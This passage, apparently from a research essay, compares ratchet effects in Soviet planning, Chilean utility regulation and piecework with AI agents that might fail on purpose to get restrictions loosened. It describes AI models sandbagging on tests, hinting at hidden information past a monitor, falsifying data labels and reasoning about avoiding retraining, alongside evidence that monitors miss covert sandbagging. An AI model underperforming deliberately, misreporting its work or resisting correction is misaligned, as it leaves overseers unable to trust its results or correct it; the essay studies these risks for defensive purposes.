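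Enterprises had to work for a rescue, however. In 1935, timber producers in the Gorky region wanted their target cut from 25 to 23 million cubic metres. They enlisted local officials, who cited technical problems, the distance from rivers and a lack of horses. The dispute went to a special commission that included the head of Gosplan and the minister of the timber industry. The commission refused to lower the target but ordered the ministry to supply 50 more tractors. According to Markevich and Gregory, superiors typically turned down requests for lower targets and then looked for ways to give producers the means to meet them.

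Something very similar happens when a coding agent fails. The developer keeps the update task the same and gives the agent more resources or permissions to do it. A planner who looked only at the Gorky target would have concluded that complaining had achieved nothing.

Political support often decided who got help. One study examined requests in 1932 and 1933 for extremely scarce motor vehicles from a reserve that the leadership controlled. Backing from a political patron predicted approval, while an economic case, such as a note from Gosplan explaining why the plan depended on the vehicles, did not. Enterprises that wanted help therefore had reason to spend time on patrons as well as on production. Not all the vehicle requests were for rescues, but they show that the distribution of scarce goods could depend little on need.

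Firms also found ways to pass their losses on. They pressed customers for higher prices, sometimes threatening trouble with the next order if a buyer refused. They introduced new products partly because planners found it hard to judge what these should cost. Some did not pay their suppliers, and the state bank eventually covered the debts. Gregory and Harrison explain that getting a subsidy also took effort, so firms turned to whichever source of relief was easiest to obtain.

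The person responsible for a failure did not always benefit from the rescue. In military research, the authorities kept loss-making establishments open but could demote or punish their managers. This gave managers less reason to fail, but the establishments could still expect support. Similarly, a developer might replace a model after a failed run but leave network access open for its successor. Replacement punishes the first model if it cares about continuing, but the next model still has looser restrictions because of the failure.

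The Soviet government did try to harden budgets. By 1931, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, wanted enterprises to arrange their own supplies and live on what customers paid them. An enterprise that broke a contract would get no money from the buyer or the bank, and would have to work out how to pay wages. At the end of 1932, he suddenly cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries. Suppliers had no instructions for rationing what they had, and customers tried to place hugely inflated orders. By spring 1933, the leadership had removed the most radical reformers.

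The historian R. W. Davies argued that such a system could not have worked with the level of investment the government was demanding. If so, the budgets could not stay hard because the targets could not be met without extra resources. A developer who gives an agent a task that requires the network will have the same difficulty keeping the network closed, and the agent may learn from those honest failures that failing gets restrictions relaxed.

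### Utilities before a price review

Price regulation of private utilities shows the incentive more clearly, because firms usually know in advance when the terms will change. Under a price cap, a regulator sets the highest price that a firm, such as an electricity distributor, may charge over several years. The firm keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs in that period. At the next review, the regulator looks at the firm's costs and sets a new cap.

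Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator reviews the cap every four years and sets each new cap equal to the firm's costs in the final year before the review. The firm's costs are 100 a year, and it finds a way to save 10. If it makes the change at the start of the first year, it gains 40 before the review. If it makes the change at the start of the fourth year, it gains only 10, because the new cap falls to 90. If it waits one more year, it gives up the 10 but keeps a cap of 100 and gains 40 over the next four years. The firm could also spend 5 more than it needs to in the fourth year. The new cap would then be 5 higher for four years, which brings in 20.

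Chile's electricity distributors cut costs after each regulatory review, then became less efficient, or at least appeared to, as the next one approached. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, measured each firm's reported costs as a share of its revenue. Costs had fallen since the introduction of price caps, as intended, but from 1989 onwards the strong initial reductions reversed every four years, coinciding with the regulator's reviews.

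The timing alone doesn't prove that the firms were padding their costs, because costs as a share of revenue also rise when revenue falls, and a firm might have honest reasons to schedule expensive work for particular years. Di Tella and Dyck therefore looked at how investors reacted. They estimated each firm's expected costs without taking the review calendar into account, and compared the estimate with the costs the firm announced each quarter. They then measured whether the firm's shares did better or worse than expected around the announcement.

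Unexpectedly high costs lowered the share price in ordinary periods but raised it during reviews. Investors apparently thought that reporting high costs during a review would earn the firm a higher price cap, and that this was worth more than the costs. This is much better evidence of strategic behaviour than the cost cycle, because an honest rise in costs should be bad news in any year. It still does not distinguish wasted money from real expenses moved into the review period, or from creative accounting.

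The share-price effects became smaller over time. If investors had fully foreseen both the high costs and the higher cap, the announcement would not have moved the share price. The effects may therefore have shrunk because investors learned to expect the manoeuvre, rather than because firms stopped attempting it or regulators stopped being misled by it.

The Chilean pattern complicates the advice to review terms less often, because an agent that knows the review date also knows when poor work will benefit it most. A developer who reviews an agent's permissions every quarter should check whether failures become more common shortly before each review. Task difficulty alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for such a pattern, unless harder tasks also tended to fall just before reviews.

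A regulator can reduce this problem by judging costs over the whole period instead of only the last year. In the example above, if the new cap equals average costs over the four years, an unnecessary 5 in the final year raises the cap by only 1.25. The firm gets its 5 back over the next four years, but loses slightly because the money arrives later. Delaying the saving of 10 no longer helps either, because the firm gains 40 whether it waits or makes the change at once, in which case 10 comes before the review and 30 afterwards. Regulators have tried other remedies, such as letting firms in Britain choose from a menu of contracts.

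### Workers who hold back

Workers on piece rates, who earn a fixed sum for each item they make, have long suspected that if they earn too much, the employer will cut the rate. Bhaskar cites workplace studies by Mathewson (1931) and Roy (1952) as evidence that workers restrict their output. The problem is especially severe when a firm installs new equipment and adjusts the standard based on early results, because neither side yet knows how much a worker can reasonably produce with it. Timing the work with a stopwatch helps only partly, because people get faster with practice.

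These studies also found that workers held back as a group. They set informal limits on output and punished colleagues who exceeded them, because one fast worker could show the employer what the machines were capable of and cause the piece rate to be cut for everybody. An employer who compares workers with one another to learn how much they can produce may therefore see only the limit they have agreed on.

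In a real workplace, it is hard to prove that someone is holding back, because the researcher doesn't know how much they could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, addressed this problem with a laboratory experiment that used a real work task. In conditions where the ratchet effect had disappeared, it came back once workers could communicate. This fits the older accounts of workers limiting output as a group, though an agreement between participants in a short experiment is much weaker than a norm that colleagues enforce every day.

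### Senior managers and the difficulty of the target

The best evidence against a general ratchet effect comes from managers near the top of firms. Many earlier studies tested for the effect by checking whether targets rose after good results. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used a model of repeated target setting to show that earlier tests can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

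A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose the head of a division expects a profit of 102 against a target of 100. The year goes unexpectedly well, partly because the division has won customers who will keep buying. The company raises the next target to 106, but the manager now expects a profit of 112, so the margin for error has grown from 2 to 6. A researcher who had only the targets would see a ratchet, even though the new target is easier to meet.

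Matějka and colleagues used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to test whether managers found their next target harder after a year of good performance. Like earlier researchers, they found strong evidence that targets rose after good results. But managers who had performed well reported that their next targets were less difficult, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for this group. On average, companies seem to have let successful managers keep some of the benefit of their success.

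The fall in difficulty was larger where long-term commitments were more credible, as ratchet theory would predict, since a company gets good results more easily when managers trust it not to exploit those results. The fall was also larger where well-performing managers knew more about their future prospects than their superiors did. This is more surprising, because private knowledge is what allows managers to hide how well they could perform. One explanation is that companies least able to judge what their managers can achieve have the most to lose by discouraging them, and so treat good results more generously.

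A manager who has just had a good year may feel confident and describe the same target as easier. The surveys also record perceived difficulty rather than effort, so they show that good results did not bring the expected penalty, but they don't directly show that nobody held back. Even so, perceived difficulty is a much closer measure of the incentive than the target alone, and managers who had done well reported easier targets, the opposite of what the ratchet effect requires.

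This result also limits what one can conclude from the Soviet evidence. Planning from the achieved level meant that targets rose after good results, but not necessarily that they became harder to reach. The evidence that Soviet managers held back has to come from their behaviour, such as hoarding capacity and concealing information from planners. That behaviour is well documented, and it would have made little sense if superiors had usually left successful factories with easier targets.

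The same caution applies to a developer's own records. If restrictions loosen more often after failures than after successes, this shows that the terms respond to results, but not that a system gains by failing. A higher spending cap, for example, doesn't help a system that never came near the old one. The opposite mistake is to infer from an unchanged target that nothing was gained. The Gorky timber trusts' target stayed the same, but extra tractors made it easier to reach.

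### When holding back was common

The contrast between Soviet managers and modern executives suggests that credible promises matter more than whether past results are used to set targets. Both groups saw their targets rise after a good year, but Soviet superiors insisted on being free to change any plan at any time, so no manager could rely on keeping the benefit of a good result. Gregory and Harrison trace this insistence to Stalin's refusal to bind himself, which spread down through every level of the hierarchy.

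Agents also held back less when success brought a reward that the principal did not control. Soviet aircraft-engine designers worked for fairly modest pay before a breakthrough because they were competing to be first. Being first earned them a reputation, much of it among other specialists, that a planner could not take back by raising next year's target. After the breakthrough, the same people wanted many times as much money to develop the invention further. In terms of the failure test, the immediate value of being first outweighed whatever the state might do later.

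Information from people with no stake in the result helped only a little. Stalin tried to get it from Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, by not holding the agency responsible for production, so that it could safely tell him the truth. But in the early 1930s Gosplan had about 900 specialists to check on an entire economy, and it depended on producers for most of its facts. Its audits were too infrequent to make concealment risky for an ordinary factory. An AI developer may be better placed because it can often rerun the same task with a different model, whereas a planner could not rebuild a steelworks under another manager to see how much it could produce.

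Agents gained most from failure where the principal badly needed the work and could not tell why it had gone wrong. The Soviet government wanted timber and weapons too much to let their producers stop, and the producers could always plausibly blame a shortfall on a lack of tractors. Chilean electricity distributors were in a similar position at each review, because the regulator had to set a price that would keep the electricity flowing and relied on the firms' own costs to set it.

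A developer who is under pressure to finish a job and decides case by case whether to loosen a restriction is more like a Soviet ministry than like the companies in the executive surveys. But the factories and utilities that exploited such arrangements stood to gain bonuses, budgets or profits, so the comparison applies to an AI system only if the system has something to gain from looser restrictions.

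## Whether an AI system has a stake in later restrictions

Unlike a factory manager, an AI system may want nothing once its task is over. A relaxation rule that rewards failure gives a system a reason to fail only if four things are true:

- It knows or guesses the rule. A system that has never connected failed runs with looser restrictions can't exploit the connection, while one that wrongly believes in it may fail for nothing.
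- It values something beyond the present task, and looser restrictions would help it get that.
- It expects to benefit itself, or expects a successor with similar aims to benefit.
- It can fail at a bearable cost. It doesn't lose too much by leaving the task undone, and the developer isn't too likely to find out.

These conditions correspond to terms in the failure test, δ(qF − qS)D > u + mK. Belief in the rule, a wider aim and an expected beneficiary are all on the left side, where the terms multiply, so removing any one of them removes the incentive, and weakening one may be enough. Suppose the developer often swaps models between runs, and the coding agent sees only an even chance that the next model will share its aims. In the invented example used earlier, the left side drops from 1.8 to 0.9, which is less than the 1.2 on the right. The agent has an incentive to fail only if that chance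 is above two thirds. It might well be that high for a replacement from the same company, which has probably gone through much the same training.

A system can gain from underperforming even if it has no interest in later tasks, provided the developer loosens the restriction while the present task is still running. Users of some coding tools can grant network access whenever the agent asks. An agent whose only goal is to finish the update could try the blocked download, report that it is stuck and get network access a minute later, instead of spending what might be an hour looking for the older copy of the library.

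### A system whose aims end with its run

Turner, who proposed raising a system's impact budget gradually, thought that such a system would have no stake in the next increase. The worry was that a system with bad aims and a large budget might pretend to be harmless. *Towards a New Impact Measure* answers that if developers start with a small budget, the same system will do the best it can within that budget.

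The argument depends on Turner's system picking the plan that scores best by the end of a fixed period, called an epoch, and ignoring anything it might do afterwards. If a larger budget arrives only in a later epoch, failing in this one lowers the system's score, and the larger budget comes too late to raise it.

Two systems that can't communicate may still cooperate if each expects the other to reason as it does, which decision theorists call acausal cooperation. The version with the small budget might fail on purpose so that the version with the large budget could use its freedom for a shared aim. Turner gave two reasons why this wouldn't happen. The small-budget version would have to count the resulting impact against its own budget, as if it had caused that impact directly, and it would have no reason to cooperate with anything outside its epoch.

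The point about the budget is weaker than it looks. Turner's scheme measures impact against doing nothing, so an idle system incurs no penalty. It could fail by staying idle and remain within even the smallest budget, whatever the developer did next. The argument therefore depends on the epoch, which Turner could write into the formula the system uses to choose its actions. Nobody writes such a formula for an agent built on a language model. Its aims, so far as it has any, come from training, and the developer has to find out how far into the future they extend.

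### Aims that outlast a run

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) classifies the systems that training might produce by their goals. Some want reward on the present episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. Others, which Carlsmith calls schemers, do well in training to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. Turner's argument fits a system that wants only reward on the episode, provided the restriction loosens after the episode ends, but it does not fit a schemer.

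A single run, as the developer defines it, may be much shorter than the episode. If training covered several attempts in a row, the system may have learned to care about all of them. Carlsmith also expects that training models to pursue long-term goals will make aims beyond the episode more likely. Developers have a commercial reason to train models this way, because customers want agents that can complete projects lasting many days.

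Such aims needn't involve power. One of Carlsmith's examples is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins and learns to want gold things in general. If that desire has no end date, a larger budget would get it more gold. Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that wants to do well by the standards in force during its training from one that wants to do well by whatever standards people apply later. The second kind has a reason to predict changes in the standards and perhaps to manipulate them. Carlsmith thinks the second kind is more likely, because further training would correct a system that kept to outdated standards.

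Formal work also gives some support to the idea that agents normally have a stake in later human decisions. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The theorems concern shutdown, so they apply to restrictions only by analogy. But a decision to grant a larger budget, like a decision to shut the agent down, affects how much the agent can achieve. An agent that fails deliberately gives up success on the current task to influence the budget decision.

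An AI system can have a stake in later restrictions even if its aims are good. Consider the case of an agent that searches for new drugs under a cap on computing time and cares about patients as much as its developer does. It can complete the current small search, or it can deliberately find nothing and probably get ten times the computing time for the next search. If it believes the larger search would help far more people, its concern for patients gives it a reason to fail.

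A faked failure would leave the developer worse off even if the system meant well. The cap exists because the developer can't yet tell a well-meaning system from a dangerous one, and a faked failure doesn't help it do so. The system may also overestimate the good it would do with more freedom. It could instead finish the search and argue openly for a higher cap. But the developer can reject an argument more easily than it can dismiss a failure, so a well-meaning system that considered only results might still choose to fail. Evidence that a system is holding back therefore doesn't establish that it is hostile.

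### Memory between sessions and cooperation between copies

Clearing a system's memory between sessions mainly affects what the system knows. It could still care about a later run that won't remember this one, just as people plant trees for others they will never meet. But it would have less evidence about the relaxation rule. An agent that remembers three blocked downloads, each followed by an open network, can work out the rule. Without memory, it has to guess from its instructions, files left by earlier runs, or its training data, which may include the manuals of coding tools. Turner left open how a system would reason about a shutdown followed by a restart.

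A developer can also conceal which runs matter. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores a related idea, in which a principal hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. Suppose the developer reconsiders the restriction after only one run in five, and the agent can't tell which. In the invented example, the expected gain from failing on any one run drops from 1.8 to 0.36, well below the 1.2 the agent loses by failing. The agent could fail on all five runs to be sure of including the right one, but it would then lose 6 in total for a single gain of 1.8.

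Cooperation between copies is a harder test of Turner's argument. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a coauthor describe a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. An agent that cares only about its own episode should press it, unless it knows that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained too, and it gets 0. An agent with no concern for the future may therefore give up a point now, which benefits its successor.

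This reasoning only partly applies to restrictions. The agent with the button doesn't know what its predecessor did, but a coding agent can see that the network is closed. It therefore knows that no earlier failure has opened the network, and failing now can't change that. In a scheme that starts small, the first version has no predecessor. To fail for a successor's sake, it would have to follow the policy it would have wanted in advance for every version, even though it can only lose by doing so. Some theories of rational choice recommend this, but it's unclear whether trained systems will reason that way.

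Copies that run at the same time are a more practical concern. Suppose a developer sets a hundred copies to work and opens the network if most of them fail. No single copy can bring that about, but one that expects the others to decide as it does can treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. Identical copies might keep to a common limit without enforcement, whereas pieceworkers had to punish colleagues who worked too fast. The copies would still need a reason to want the network open.

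### Training a system to ignore the future

If the stake comes from caring about later runs, one remedy is to train systems not to care about them, a property AI researchers call myopia. In the failure test, myopia sets δ to zero, which removes any gain from failing.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a working training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total reward, so an early action gets credit for rewards that come much later. Their method gives each step credit only for its own reward. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds an estimate of how much the step will help later, without seeing what it led to. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

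In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured scores were high even though its programs were poor. The myopic method led to lower measured scores but better programs. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but the myopic method did not.

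In both experiments, the model could use an early step to set up a later reward, as it would by failing deliberately. Trivial tests and slanted summaries lost it little reward at the time, but a deliberate failure would forfeit the reward for the first run. Myopic training should therefore work at least as well against deliberate failure, because it would both discourage the failed run and give no credit for the later benefits.

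The protection disappears if those benefits affect the overseer's rating. In the loan experiment, when Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by the decision a frozen model then made from it, the hidden signalling returned. A developer would bring back the incentive in the same way by rating a failed run leniently because opening the network had turned out well.

Myopia also makes systems less useful, because an overseer can't give credit for a good step without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Their method would be unlikely to produce such a move, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. In more ordinary work, a coding agent with no interest in later runs has no reason to leave clear notes for the next session unless the overseer rewards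 them.

A developer can let the system look further ahead, but *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* warns that nobody knows how to set the limit. The system may be uncompetitive if the limit is too short and deceptive if it is too long. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the trade-off between safety and usability as an open problem. Preventing deliberate failure is a narrower goal, which only requires the limit to fall before the developer next reconsiders the restriction.

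It is hard to check whether myopic training has worked. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method removes the incentive that comes from training but doesn't guarantee how the system will behave. For instance, a model that developers have given a "character" might pursue long-term plans that training never rewarded. Hubinger and a coauthor add that a perfectly myopic system can still have the wrong aim, such as failing the present task.

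A developer could look for hidden aims with what *Scheming AIs* calls an honest test. The developer puts the system in a real situation where acting on its true aims is its best option, and makes sure the system knows this. A system that wants only reward on the episode will misbehave if misbehaviour earns reward. A schemer has more reason to keep hiding, so a system that behaves well on the test may be harmless or may be a schemer waiting for a later chance. The system also has to believe the developer, which it may not do if the developer has deceived it in other tests.

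### Learning to fail without a plan

A system could also learn to underperform without planning to or caring about its future. Suppose a training episode has the coding agent try the update with the network closed, then opens the network if the agent fails and lets it try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the reward reinforces everything the agent did in the episode, including the first failure.

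In an invented example, a success is worth 1, and a proper first attempt succeeds half the time but incurs a 0.1 penalty for slowness. A second attempt, with the network open, succeeds 95% of the time. The average reward for trying properly is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.875, compared with 0.95 for giving up at once and waiting for the network. Training will gradually make the agent give up sooner, even if it has no concept of a developer or a relaxation rule.

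Without the penalty for slowness, trying properly would earn 0.975, and training would favour it. The danger therefore arises when trying properly is penalised, or when the open network also helps with further tasks in the same episode. If each attempt earned credit only for its own result, a proper first attempt would earn 0.4 and giving up would earn nothing.

This is an inference from how reinforcement learning assigns credit, and the closest experimental evidence comes from much simpler systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which an agent can "cooperate" with its future self by giving up half a point of reward in the current round to gain a full point in the next. Training counted only the current round's reward, and under ordinary training the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

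The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate. Training still gave them no credit for later rounds, but agents that had made the sacrifice earlier tended to have higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Even without an outer loop, three of five agents trained with another standard method kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last move is usually in good conditions when it cooperates, which makes cooperating seem more rewarding than it is.

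A developer may create a similar outer loop by training several versions of a model, loosening each one's restrictions after failures and keeping the version with the best overall record. Each agent in the game had only one adjustable number, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but gives little idea of how large it would be in a language model.

Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by rotating the agents through copies of the game, so that each agent's sacrifice benefited a different agent. The same remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

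If the agent still gave up in this way after training, a developer who relaxed restrictions after failure would be relying on false evidence, even though the agent would not be underperforming strategically.

### When training on results can remove underperformance

Carlsmith has also proposed a hypothesis about when training can remove underperformance, called "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". Under this hypothesis, if a model that is not wildly superhuman is able to do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get it to do the task, with rare exceptions. For example, hacking a computer is a checkable task if only a successful hacker could make the computer display a blue banana. Developers who don't know how to break in would still know if the model had. Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

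Two things help training overcome strategic underperformance. The ability is already in the model, and each success that people can verify gives training something to strengthen. A spy in a weapons laboratory can do just enough good work to keep the job, but the laboratory can't adjust the spy's brain a little each time the work goes well, which is roughly what training does to a model.

The main objection is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with. If a model that is holding back still succeeds once in a thousand tries, ten thousand tries will produce about ten successes to build on, but if it succeeds only once in a billion, they will almost certainly produce none. In an extreme case, copies of a model might plan to use a secret phrase to start a coordinated attack. Developers could check a guess at the phrase by showing it to another copy, but if the model never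 produces the phrase, they have nothing to reinforce.

Developers who can do a task themselves can avoid this problem by training the model on demonstrations. A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore covers only tasks that people can already perform. A model that is holding back may be unable to tell which tasks those are. If it fails at one, the developers may retrain it and change its aims. AISI notes that a system aware of its training may want to avoid modification. Retraining would be part of K in the failure test, so a model that is unsure what people can do might perform honestly. The developer's protection then comes partly from the model's uncertainty and could weaken as the model learns what people can do.

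Critics have also questioned what it means for a model to be "able" to do a task. If it means that a little training brings out the ability, the hypothesis is true by definition. One proposed definition is that a model is able to do a task if about a thousand good demonstrations would teach it, even if nobody can currently produce them. Developers could then spend much more on bringing out the ability, perhaps 1% of the cost of the model's initial training. That is generous for one ability, but bringing out a thousand separate abilities would cost ten times as much as the initial training. Developers would have to hope that training a model to stop holding back on a few tasks also made it stop on the rest. A model might also fake a result well enough to pass the check, or find a way to steer its own training.

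The hypothesis looks most promising for routine work such as the coding agent's update, because running the program shows whether the update worked and a competent programmer could usually demonstrate the solution. But the developer would have to keep the network closed throughout training, because opening it after failures could reinforce them. If training never produced a success, the developer still wouldn't know whether the agent was hiding its ability or the update required the network. Most users who set restrictions day to day can't retrain the model, so they depend on the training its maker gave it.

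Training on results is least reliable where people can't judge the work well, as with ideas for new research. In such cases, a model can earn reward for ideas that merely look good while withholding its best ones.

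## What tests of AI models show

Language models can lower their scores when a high score would lead to retraining or restriction, but in most experiments the researchers also gave them a reason to do so. No published experiment appears to have tested the coding agent's situation, in which failing at useful work leads to looser restrictions.

Research on this question goes back to two findings from 2024. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts that van der Weij and colleagues showed leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that some leading models underperformed strategically without being instructed to. *Propensities Please* also cites a 2025 study by OpenAI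 and Apollo among the evidence that models may behave differently when they believe someone is testing them, which makes later results harder to interpret.

The usual experiment gives a model the same questions with and without a warning that a high score will lead to retraining or restriction. If the score falls only with the warning, the model had the ability and didn't use it. This comparison can miss models that deliberately avoid learning a skill, because they will score badly either way. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes these models from ones that hide an ability they already have.

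### A penalty for high scores

The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* gave Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, one attempt at each of 135 data-analysis questions. In the plain version, Kimi simply answered. In the other, a note presented each question as part of a test of whether the model could sabotage research. According to the note, Kimi had already answered ten questions correctly, which was the limit, and models that exceeded it would have their capacity for sabotage removed.

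The researchers also told Kimi in standing instructions that its only goal was to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to retraining, after which it could no longer help anyone. They told it to avoid this by underperforming on such tests without revealing that it was doing so.

The researchers counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was wrong and a second model, reading the whole transcript, judged the error deliberate. For the test with the note, they included only questions that Kimi had answered correctly without it. Kimi sandbagged none of 132 questions without the note and 43% of 110 questions with it.

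In half of the runs with the note, Kimi expressed doubt in its reasoning that the test was real, and it nearly always answered honestly in those runs. When it accepted the note, it sandbagged about 95% of the time. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that described the test as real. After this training, Kimi's doubts almost disappeared, and it sandbagged on 96% of 116 questions. On six variants with a different setting or a differently worded note, its sandbagging rate rose from 47% to 86%.

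The documents also made the penalty sound worse by describing models that had lost the ability to plan an analysis, check results or run code, and were retired by their owner within a month. Part of the increase in sandbagging could therefore come from the harsher penalty rather than from stronger belief in it. But Kimi had already sandbagged nearly every time it believed the original note, so belief alone could explain most of the change. A rule that relaxes restrictions after failure may similarly have little effect on a system that doubts the developer will follow it.

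Kimi was instructed to underperform on dangerous-abilities tests, so the experiment shows when the model would apply that plan, but not whether it would think of the plan itself. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) tested three older models without such an instruction. Each model worked on a simulated computer with a file of questions and a file of documentation. According to the documentation, a score above 50% would trigger "unlearning" (the removal of abilities) in one condition, and a low score would trigger it in the comparison condition.

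This plain warning had little effect. Across arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, every model's score changed by less than five percentage points, and one programming score rose. Each result came from 600 samples, or 164 for programming. The models had read the warning in every trial, so they had not missed it.

Chaudhary then had another AI model repeatedly rewrite the documentation to lower scores. The new texts contained fake technical analyses, urgent warnings and testimonials from models that had supposedly lost their abilities. Arithmetic scores fell from 98–100% to 4–27%. The process kept texts that lowered scores, whatever the reason, so the result shows how far a hostile prompt can lower a model's scores rather than how models respond to ordinary incentives.

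Chaudhary argues that the models were reasoning strategically rather than just following instructions. In 2,419 cases of underperformance, replacing the model's written reasoning with its reasoning from the comparison condition restored the correct answer 99.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the written reasoning determined the answer, but weaker evidence about motive. A model that was only doing what the documentation seemed to call for would also have written down a plan to fail, and replacing that plan with a correct worked solution would have corrected its answer just as well.

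The next table compares these results with those of an OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Astra answered each of 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge three times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when the testers told the model to sandbag, even though they threatened no consequence.

| Test | Samples per condition | Ordinary result | Result with warning or instruction | What the prompt supplied |
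|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Propensities Please*, data analysis | 110 to 132 | 0% sandbagged | 43% sandbagged, or 96% after training | A goal, a penalty and an instruction to underperform |
| Chaudhary, arithmetic, plain warning | 600 | 98–100% correct | 94–100% correct | A penalty |
| Chaudhary, arithmetic, rewritten warning | 600 | 98–100% correct | 4–27% correct | A penalty, with text designed to lower scores |
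| OpenAI, dangerous knowledge | 1,200 | 84.8% correct | 68.9% correct | An instruction to underperform |

### Failing on purpose takes skill

A model may plan to fail and still answer correctly. Under the rewritten warning, GPT-4o-mini still correctly answered 78% of the general-knowledge questions it had got right in Chaudhary's comparison condition, even though its reasoning showed an intention to fail. In one case, it wrote that it would choose the wrong figure of $25,300 to protect itself, then submitted the correct $23,000. On arithmetic questions, the intention almost always led to a wrong answer.

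Small models have trouble failing convincingly even when told to. A model that knows the right answers and avoids them should score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes a pilot in which small models were told to sandbag, and none of the twelve combinations tested showed a significant drop below chance. Llama-3-8B instead chose option E or F 58% of the time, apparently favouring a position on the page over a particular wrong answer.

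Evidence on programming is mixed. Under the rewritten warnings, Llama-3.3-70B's programming score fell from 87% to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stayed at 87%. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sandbagging on 50 software tasks, even when the testers asked for it. But the coding agent would need much less skill to fail deliberately than to write a plausible bug, because it would only have to stop looking before it found the older copy of the library.

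### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, contain little sign of models deliberately underperforming without being told to. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute found no cases of the model sabotaging AI safety research without instructions to do so, and very few cases of it refusing to help with such research.

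How reassuring this is depends on whether monitors would detect sandbagging. When OpenAI told its models to sandbag on the dangerous-knowledge questions, the first stage of its ordinary monitoring system flagged almost none of it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. They are therefore evidence that Astra is able to evade monitors, but not that it is inclined to. In the failure test, they inform the estimate of m, the chance of discovery, which may be close to zero for a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question.

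Monitoring may work better on a coding agent, whose logs show which files it looked at. OpenAI's monitor caught a larger share of the instructed sandbagging on software tasks than on other tasks, but still less than half.

Sandbagging could also distort the tests developers use to show that a model can't deceive them. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was moderately confident that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't keep secrets well enough to hide bad aims during testing. Its confidence was limited partly because it had not trained the model specifically on the tasks to bring out its full ability, so the model might have been sandbagging.

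Apollo Research came closer to finding a model that deliberately did poor work without being told to. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Falsifying labels is dishonest, but the models could just as easily have done it as a shortcut as to influence later decisions.

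Apollo warned that these low rates did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because the model often recognised the tests. Astra's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the same high setting. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees, the rate was lower, at 9.6%, but still above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. These figures count only recognition that appears in a model's written reasoning, so they miss any that it leaves out.

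A model that recognises a sandbagging experiment as a test may perform honestly for either of two reasons. It may want to seem trustworthy to the researchers watching, or it may disbelieve the stated consequence, as Kimi often did, and see no point in failing. Neither reason need apply when a developer really does loosen restrictions after failures, because the agent would be doing real work and the logs of earlier runs would contain evidence of the rule. Laboratory tests might therefore understate how strongly a system would respond to a developer's actual habits.

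### Other explanations for a low score

A model can score badly for several reasons unrelated to the consequences of the score. The table lists patterns that would help a researcher tell these reasons apart.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails just as often when nothing depends on the result |
| Refusal | The model openly declines the task |
| Low effort | The model does less work whenever failure is cheap, even if looser terms would be of no use to it |
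| Imitation of a role | The score changes with the story in the prompt, even when the incentives stay the same |
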